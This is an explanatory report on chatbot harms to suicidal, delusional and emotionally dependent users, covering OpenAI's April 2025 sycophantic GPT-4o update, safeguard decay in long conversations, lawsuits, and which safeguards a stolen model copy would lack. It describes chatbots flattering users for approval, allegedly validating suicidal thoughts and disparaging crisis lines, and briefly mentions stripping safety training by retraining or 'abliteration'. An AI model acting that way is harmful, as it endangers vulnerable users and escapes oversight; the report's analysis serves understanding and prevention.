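# Harms to vulnerable chatbot users found after release, and which fixes a stolen model would lack

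## What the chatbots are, and what a copy of a model contains

An AI chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the best known, opened to the public in November 2022 and had hundreds of millions of users within three years. A small share of them came to it suicidal, delusional or very lonely. Families, journalists and state attorneys general have since described chatbot conversations that they allege made such people's conditions worse. OpenAI and Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, responded by changing their products.

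Some of the fixes changed the underlying model, which OpenAI retrained to respond differently to people in distress. Others changed the service through which people reach a model, adding age limits, reminders to take a break, and a switch to another model when a conversation turns sensitive. Customers get both together and have little reason to distinguish them, but someone who stole the model would get whatever training it had received without any of the service.

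### How a chat product is built

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. It picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. These likelihoods depend on the model's weights, which CBS News describes as billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

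In the main training run, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts a vast body of text well. The model can then continue a news story or a quarrel, but it converses erratically. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model sample replies, or score the replies it produces, and adjust the weights to make preferred replies more likely. A chatbot's tone, how readily it contradicts a user and how it responds to a mention of suicide all depend heavily on post-training. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced an OpenAI update for which clinicians wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts and rated different models' answers.

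Post-training changes how likely a model is to give particular replies. It doesn't add an explicit instruction to the weights, such as "give the helpline number here", as a programmer might in ordinary software. A model that has learned to recommend a crisis line will therefore usually do so but sometimes fail, which is why OpenAI reports its progress as percentages of replies.

The weights stay fixed while people use the model. Each time someone sends a message, the service assembles a new text as the model's input. It normally begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company has written and the user ordinarily does not see. The conversation so far follows, including the model's own replies, up to a maximum length, and the newest message comes last. The model has no other record of its exchanges with the user. After a hundred exchanges, the system prompt may be small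 compared with the conversation.

Memory across chats works the same way. The service stores notes about a user, or searches the user's older conversations, and inserts the notes or search results into the input of a new conversation. The notes belong to the account and don't change the model's weights. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them did something similar by hand. This user had the chatbot write a passage meant to preserve its personality in spite of safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another, revising it along the way.

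Other programs run between the user and the model. Filters, which engineers often call classifiers, label messages or draft replies as safe or unsafe, and some are language models with their own weights. OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, its announcement of a model for this labeling, that it trains its models to respond safely and also adds layers that detect and handle unsafe content. When the service classes a message as sensitive, routing sends it to a different model. Account features include age checks, parental controls and time limits.

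Chatbot companies also have people who review conversations and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned and reported accounts for misuse. CBS News notes that the company could detect the misuse partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees.

### Trained-in fixes and service safeguards

A company can try to prevent a harmful kind of reply by training the model, which changes its weights, or by adding safeguards to the service that runs it. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained-in fixes but not the service safeguards. OpenAI announced both kinds of change in October 2025. It post-trained the model to recognize distress, calm a conversation down and point people to professional care. It also changed the service by widening access to crisis hotlines, re-routing sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks.

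Two remedies can look the same to a user even though one is in the model's weights and the other is in the service around it. If a reply to a frightened user includes 988, the number of the American crisis line, the model may have produced it because post-training made such a reply likely; OpenAI trains its models to direct people to helplines. If the app displays the same number in a panel beside the conversation, that is a service safeguard. The system prompt is harder to classify because it can steer the model strongly, but it belongs to the service because the company adds it from outside the model, even though anyone running a copy of the weights could write a new one.

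### What a stolen snapshot would hold

A snapshot is a copy of a model's weights as they stood on one date. The date matters because companies change a model while keeping its name. OpenAI measured its October 2025 improvements against the August 15 version of GPT-5, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It labels a later version gpt-5-oct-3. ChatGPT's users got the new default without installing anything. Someone who had copied the August weights would still have the August model a year later, with any faults OpenAI had since trained out of its own.

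The weights are a set of very large files. To use them, a thief would need software that runs the model and enough suitable chips, but no connection to the company. People already run open-weight models this way, using weights that the makers publish for anyone to download. OpenAI has released two such models under the name gpt-oss. It directs users to download them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and lists common programs that run them on rented or private machines. It does not offer them through its own API, which outside software uses to reach the models on OpenAI's servers.

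That independence makes a copy harder to keep safe. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could retrain a released model to bypass its refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. It also told developers that in some settings they would need extra safeguards to replicate those built into its own products. A stolen model could lack more safeguards than a released one. A company that publishes weights can prepare the model for use outside its own service, but the maker of a stolen model might have relied on that service to provide safeguards.

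The thief would not have the company's servers or the filters, routing and stored memories that run on them. The thief would also lack the user accounts, with their age records, parental settings and chat histories, and the staff who review worrying conversations. The company could not see what people typed into the copy. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone" and that users can bypass them. This is true of safeguards in the service, but trained-in behavior lasts until somebody removes it through further training or "abliteration", a way of stripping out a model's safety constraints. An unaltered copy would answer a suicidal user much as the original did on the day of the theft, apart from differences caused by the missing system prompt.

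*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists what the winning bidder would receive if the bankruptcy court approved the sale: the brand, the website and mobile apps, the AI models, and the accounts of adult users with their characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 would not transfer. A thief who took only the weights would have the AI models and none of the other items.

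### General assistants and companion apps

ChatGPT is a general assistant. People use it to draft letters, write code, settle arguments or talk about their day, and OpenAI sells it for all of these uses. It had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*, a repost of a Decrypt news article. At that size, a pattern found in 0.15% of weekly users involves 1.2 million people.

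A companion app sells conversation, usually with a persona that has a name and a temperament. Character.AI appeared in 2022. Its users set a character's name, voice, description and greeting and can then publish it for others to talk to, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Such a description can be given to the model as input text, so one set of weights can play many characters. Character.AI's characters include cartoon figures, celebrities and, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), personas that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

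Character.AI is far smaller than ChatGPT, but its users spend a long time on it. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it had about 12 million monthly active users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that Adams did not say whether the figures date from before or after the company stopped minors from chatting freely. In January 2026, LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company* had reported more than 20 million monthly users. The two counts may use different definitions, so they are weak evidence of a decline.

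Companion apps and general assistants differ more in marketing than in use. Moore and colleagues collect American surveys in which 16% of adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In one survey of teenagers, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support, while in another, 52% reported regularly using AI for companionship. Differences in question wording probably explain much of that gap. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude, a general assistant, as emotional support, advice, companionship or similar. A person can therefore become attached to a product that nobody designed as a companion.

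### The three harms

Suicide-related failures are replies to a user thinking of suicide or self-harm that encourage or assist the act, or that fail to guide the user toward help. Delusion reinforcement means replies that affirm or elaborate on a user's false, fixed belief. Emotional dependence, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance, is attachment to a chatbot to the detriment of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

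One person can suffer more than one of these harms. According to the Illinois Attorney General's summary, a 2024 wrongful-death suit against Character.AI alleged that its chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. OpenAI also says that its counts of affected users overlap, because some users show possible signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance.

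Newspapers often call the delusion cases "AI psychosis", but this is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a broader clinical condition in which delusions occur together with hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and trouble functioning. A delusion is a single symptom, which the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Chat logs can contain statements that look delusional, but they cannot by themselves establish the rest of the condition. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. They also note that people had delusions about machines long before chatbots. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them; unlike a chatbot, that machine was imaginary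 and could not reply.

### Main events, 2025–2026

- April 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flatters users and agrees with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy.
- August 26, 2025: The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death.
- October 27, 2025: OpenAI announces that it has retrained ChatGPT's default model for conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance.
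- November 25, 2025: Character.AI reaches its announced deadline for ending open-ended chat for users under 18.
- October 12, 2026: Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, files for bankruptcy in Delaware, as it records in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).
- October 14, 2026: Eight states file separate suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT endangers children and other vulnerable users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*

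## Why testing before release missed these harms

The rarity of distress among users only partly explains why testing missed these harms. When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had retrained ChatGPT, it also estimated how many users show signs of distress. The shares are so small that a trial with a few thousand conversations would include hardly any of these people. But rarity cannot explain why OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025, or why it had no standard test for emotional reliance until that October.

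### How many users show signs of distress

For each harm, OpenAI estimated the share of users in a given week who show signs of it and the share of messages that contain such signs. The numbers of people in the third column are the shares of users multiplied by about 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
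| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for users, explicit signs only; for messages, also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so together they contain at least 1.2 million people and at most about 3 million, which would be the total if nobody belonged to more than one group. Each figure covers a single week, so the number over a year is probably higher.

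These are counts of people who show signs of trouble, not of bad replies, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition. In any population of 800 million, some people are suicidal or psychotic in a given week. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

Some clinicians suspect that OpenAI understates the risk. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that mental health professionals consider people prone to delusional thinking among the most vulnerable. Studies suggest that this group could include 5% to 15% of the population. That range measures susceptibility, while OpenAI's 0.07% measures visible signs in one week, so both could be right.

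### What a random sample can find

If a fraction p of conversations contains some problem, the chance that n independent random conversations all lack it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one case is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, this reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If a problem occurs in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random conversations to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 conversations, the chance is only about 10%. OpenAI published rates per message, and the same calculation applies to messages picked at random. To be equally sure of finding at least one example, a tester would need about 30,000 messages for possible signs of psychosis or mania, 10,000 for heightened attachment, and 6,000 for suicidal thoughts or intent.

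If one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in distress, a tester would need a sample of about 30,000 conversations to be likely to find one. Bad replies to these users are rarer still. If a model answered badly in one out of ten of these conversations, the rate would be 1 in 100,000, and the tester would need a sample of about 300,000. Finding one bad reply would also give almost no idea of how common they are. To estimate the rate to within roughly 10%, the tester would need about a hundred bad replies, and so about ten million conversations.

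Small studies of users can also miss rare harms. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random group of that size has only about a 50% chance of including one of them. The study could still compare heavy users with light ones, because everyone in it used the chatbot to some degree.

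A larger trial would include vulnerable users, but harm to them might not show up in its averages. If a company gave a new model to 100,000 people for a week, about 70 might show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all 70 disliked the new model, the average approval rating would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. And they might not dislike it. A user whose chatbot agrees that he has made a historic discovery has good reason to click thumbs-up and come back the next day. A company that measures clicks and return visits would count him as satisfied.

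### Why rare cases are hard to count

After release, a company has more than enough conversations but can't read them all, so it uses a classifier to pick out the worrying ones. For example, a problem might occur in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and a very good classifier might have 99% sensitivity, meaning it flags 99% of the real cases, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of the other conversations unflagged.

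Out of a million conversations, 100 contain the problem, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 conversations. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are right, so reviewers would have to read about a hundred flagged conversations to find each real case.

Counting the flags would suggest that the problem affects 1% of conversations, a hundred times the true rate. Small changes in the classifier would also hide any change among users. If a new version wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, the number of flags would rise by about 1,000, ten times the number of real cases.

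In a footnote, OpenAI compares this difficulty to screening for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A stricter classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases, and OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to avoid this. Its announcement gives no error rates for the classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether false alarms make the 0.07% figure too high or missed cases make it too low.

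### Tests aimed at a known harm

Testers who write their own test conversations can test for a problem however rare it is among real users. For example, they can write a thousand messages from invented users who believe that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and see how a model responds to each.

OpenAI had such tests by October 2025, with more than 1,000 conversations for each of the three areas, chosen because they were likely to draw a bad reply. By its automated grading, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in only 27% of the mental-health conversations and 50% of those about emotional reliance. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, since the conversations were deliberately hard. But a tester with a couple of dozen of them would have seen failures without waiting for millions of users.

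Developers have to think of a harm before they can test for it. OpenAI describes its safety measures for suicide and self-harm as longstanding, but it did not add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models until October 2025. Testing before release missed those two harms more because the standard tests did not cover them than because they were rare.

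Even where a test existed, it could be too narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety testing, gives GPT-4o the maximum score of 1 for avoiding unsafe output involving self-harm instructions, in both text and speech. Because that score can't go any higher, the test can't distinguish GPT-4o from a safer model. A test for forbidden instructions also can't show whether a model would encourage a suicidal user to confide in someone, or whether its safeguards would weaken over a long conversation.

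Researchers have tried to predict rare behaviors from small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a given bad behavior. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows, so a developer can extend the trend to far more questions than it has tried. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions, for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The method helps developers anticipate rare behaviors, but they still have to name a behavior before measuring it. When the paper appeared in February 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to which it could have applied the method.

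A developer can also test a model on messages that resemble its real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is part of this work and cites a March 2026 estimate, based on representative prompts, of how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking behaves. Such prompts may expose problems that nobody thought to test for, but finding the rarest ones still requires the sample sizes worked out above.

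### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic with ordinary users, so rarity cannot explain why testing missed the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a detailed account of the training and the review.

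OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, each with new post-training. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which each reply's score combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The balance between these signals shapes the model's character.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favor replies that agree with them. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad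 effect.

OpenAI then reviewed the new model. The offline evaluations, which the company runs before users see a model, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some in-house experts who chatted with the model thought it felt slightly off. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

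The model did well in OpenAI's tests, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether users approved of the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. A sycophantic model would do well in both the training and the test. Adding more test users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about sycophancy.

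Former and current employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more pointed account. They said OpenAI had made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and flattered users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. In both accounts, people who talked with the model noticed something that the numbers did not show.

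OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users complained right away about unearned flattery. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a service safeguard and the rollback replaced the weights, so a thief who had copied the weights over that weekend would have had the sycophantic model without either fix.

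The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI told users they now had an earlier version with more balanced behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to their investigation, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

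The April update made sycophancy obvious to the public, but it cannot explain all of the troubling conversations, because some came before it and others came after the rollback. In March, OpenAI executives were already receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was showing them the secrets of the universe. Adam Raine, whose parents later sued the company, died on April 11, two weeks before the update came out.

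OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat problems of behavior and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and act on experts' doubts even when the A/B results looked good. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts told the New York Times they were astounded OpenAI did not already have one.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm

OpenAI has described learning about the problem from people's use of ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the March emails drew attention to behavior "we hadn't seen before". OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus.

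OpenAI had faced a similar problem in 2020, when its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they relied on the companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety research at OpenAI. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff disagreed about what to do, and some argued that adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

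Her test shows that finding a dangerous reply didn't take a large number of users, since one employee who knew what to ask found it before ChatGPT existed. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have predicted how often such replies would occur years later in a general assistant with a different model and far more users.

Emotional reliance is better documented. In the August 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported that early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases appeared benign but needed further study, and noted that a model able to remember details about a user could create dependence. It expected more diverse users, along with academic and internal research, to help define the risk. In effect, it planned to learn some of this after release. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests fourteen months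 after publishing the card.

OpenAI did not act on some early findings at first. After its study with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, the company's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

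The company's investigators searched its records for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological crisis. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is correct, the software detected the problem in his case, but the flags did not lead to an effective response.

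The complaint calls his death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices". IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that other plaintiffs, in complaints from November 2025, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before an expected Google announcement.

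Independent reporting supports the single-week figure, but for different tests. A Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted reports that OpenAI hurried through a new protocol for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A member of the team responsible acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The system card says that outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, so some testing began well before that week and some continued after the launch.

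More time for the catastrophic-risk tests would not by itself have revealed delusion reinforcement or emotional dependence, because those tests weren't designed to find them. A later launch might have given testers more time for long, open-ended conversations with the model, but it's unclear whether they would have used it that way.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of it, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had rushed the model out without full testing and was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. OpenAI's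 *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

GPT-4o's perfect self-harm score in the system card is consistent with the claim that it passed its tests, but the tests may have been too narrow. The claim that suicidal people's use of a chatbot was unforeseeable is harder to defend, since OpenAI already tested its models' answers about suicide. The company has a stronger case that it could not have foreseen the delusions. Researchers had warned since 2021 about models that seek human approval above all else, but the New York Times reporting describes no internal warning before March 2025 that flattery might draw large numbers of users into delusional beliefs.

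## Suicide cases and the failure of safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI had prepared for suicidal users longer than for delusional or dependent ones. Since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with sympathy and steer people toward help. On August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which described these measures and acknowledged that they could fail in long conversations.

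### The safeguards in August 2025

Helpline referrals were trained into the model. OpenAI wrote that its models direct people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain and an online directory of helplines elsewhere, and that "this logic is built into model behavior". OpenAI also ran safeguards outside the model. Classifiers checked the model's replies and blocked those that broke its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested taking a break.

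A small team at OpenAI reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts or alert the police. OpenAI described no such review for users who might harm themselves, and said it was not reporting those cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A suicidal user therefore depended mainly on the model to give a good reply and on the classifiers to block a bad one. OpenAI admitted that some bad replies got through, usually because a classifier had rated the content as less severe than it was.

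### How the trained response weakens

OpenAI said its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT refers a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent but, much later in the same conversation, might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so only the text it receives has changed.

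OpenAI did not explain the cause, but the way a language model produces replies suggests one. Early in a conversation, the input is short, so if someone sends three messages about homework and then writes that he wants to die, that last message stands out. Post-training has made the model very likely to reply to it with a helpline.

By the five-hundredth message, the input may contain weeks of conversation, including hundreds of the model's own replies. A language model tends to continue a text in the same manner. If its earlier replies read like those of a close friend who always agrees, another reply of that kind becomes more likely and an abrupt referral to a crisis line becomes less likely. Post-training still affects the model's replies, but the earlier conversation now works against it. Any bad reply also becomes part of the input and makes a similar one more likely.

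Once a conversation exceeds the model's maximum input length, its oldest messages may drop out, including the first mention of suicide. If the chatbot has memory across chats, a note that the user has been suicidal could keep the model careful in a new conversation. Notes only about shared jokes and a pet name would carry over the intimacy without the warning. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

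OpenAI's statement confirms that the safeguards weaken in long conversations, but it doesn't show how fast, because it gives no failure rates for short and long conversations. A copy of the weights would have the same weakness.

Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model mishandles 1% of the messages that mention suicide. A user who sends one such message has a 1% chance of getting a bad reply. A user who sends 41 has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.99^41) of getting at least one. If the failure rate rose to 5% after the first 20 of those messages, the chance would be about 72%.

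This calculation assumes that each failure is independent of the last, but bad replies probably cluster, because each one shapes the next. For the same overall failure rate, fewer users would then get any bad replies, but those who did would get many. The average over all replies could therefore look excellent even if a few people had long conversations that went badly wrong. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later said its retrained model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. The risk this implies for a user depends on whether the figure counts single replies or whole conversations.

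### What four families allege

Adam Raine, who was 16, first used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as homework, then began to write about his mental health. According to Fortune (2025), his parents allege that he disclosed suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. They also allege that it gave him the kind of information OpenAI trains its models to withhold. Fortune reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

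The second number is less damning than it sounds because it mixes good replies with bad ones. Replies that give the full name of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline and replies that encourage someone to die both count as mentions.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The two accounts are compatible, because ChatGPT could have recommended help a hundred times and still given harmful replies in between, which is roughly the pattern OpenAI describes for long conversations. They disagree about who is responsible. OpenAI argues from its account that he misused the product, but a safeguard for suicidal people has to work even for users who don't want it to.

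Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and game consoles. Later she confided in it about her relationship and about suicide. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and her death on July 2, 2025, according to IBTimes UK. The Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026) gives the number as "more than a dozen times".

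According to the suit, OpenAI's systems never flagged these conversations for human review or ended them. Kristie Carrier also alleges that ChatGPT criticized crisis hotlines and her daughter's partner, validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts and urged her to keep talking to it. If so, this was much worse than failing to refer her to help, because the replies turned her against the services that OpenAI had trained the model to recommend.

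Futurism's *Closed Circle* identifies the model in the suit as GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, so an earlier model presumably answered any disclosures in the first four months of that year. In *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, a press release from her lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center, Kristie Carrier calls for OpenAI to stop certain conversations automatically. This service safeguard would prevent further bad replies however long the conversation had become, but it would also cut off a person who might have nobody else to talk to at that moment.

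Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that ChatGPT went from a useful resource to a confidant, then an unlicensed therapist and finally a "suicide coach", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. She alleges that its replies romanticized death and reassured him that he should not fear it. A filter that looks only for forbidden instructions could miss such replies. CBS News mentions no crisis referral, break reminder or human intervention in his case, but doesn't rule them out.

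The complaint says Gordon's final exchange ended in late October and police found his body three days later. He therefore died within about a week of OpenAI's October 27 announcement of the retrained GPT-5, but he probably wasn't using that model. CBS News calls the version he used "ChatGPT 4", and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the group of lawsuits that includes his mother's arose from GPT-4o.

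OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, so people could still talk to the older model for more than three months after the announcement. If Gordon was one of them, his death shows the limits of retraining one model while others remain available, but it is not evidence that the retraining failed. ChatGPT might also have routed some of his messages to a safer model; CBS News does not report whether it did.

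The family of Mathias Habib, who was 15, sued on October 16, 2026. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months. The lawyers call the safeguards insufficient but do not say whether ChatGPT ever recommended a helpline, whether a classifier flagged anything, or whether OpenAI knew his age. Their announcement also omits the date of his death and the model he used, so readers cannot tell from it which of OpenAI's updates, if any, he had received.

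If the account is right, the conversation may have become dangerous without any single message that clearly called for a crisis response. A model trained to react to statements of intent could then have had none to react to until very late. OpenAI has since worked on this kind of case, and in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) it announced updates to help ChatGPT notice subtle or changing signs of risk over time.

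### The lawsuits

In November 2025, three months after the Raines sued, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes them as a possible start to mass litigation. Four of the suits concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, allege psychological harm.

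The lawyers in those seven cases asked California's courts to coordinate them with the Raines' suit. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026, in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and added four newer cases, including one filed by Gordon's mother. The families keep separate lawsuits under coordination, but one judge manages them all. Murphy paused all twelve cases, including the Raines' suit, which had been filed first, until the new judge took over.

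According to the petition for coordination, the plaintiffs all claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. They allege that OpenAI tested it too little, failed to warn users and designed it to create psychological dependency. They point to its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy, constant availability and tendency to keep an exchange going. Several of these features would also make conversations longer, and OpenAI admits that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, cautions that the petition is partisan.

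The number of suits has grown quickly. Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) counted 18 similar cases in California on June 11. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen six weeks later and said plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. The growth is a poor measure of how often the harm occurs, because families may sue long after a death, and publicity prompts people to look through old chats.

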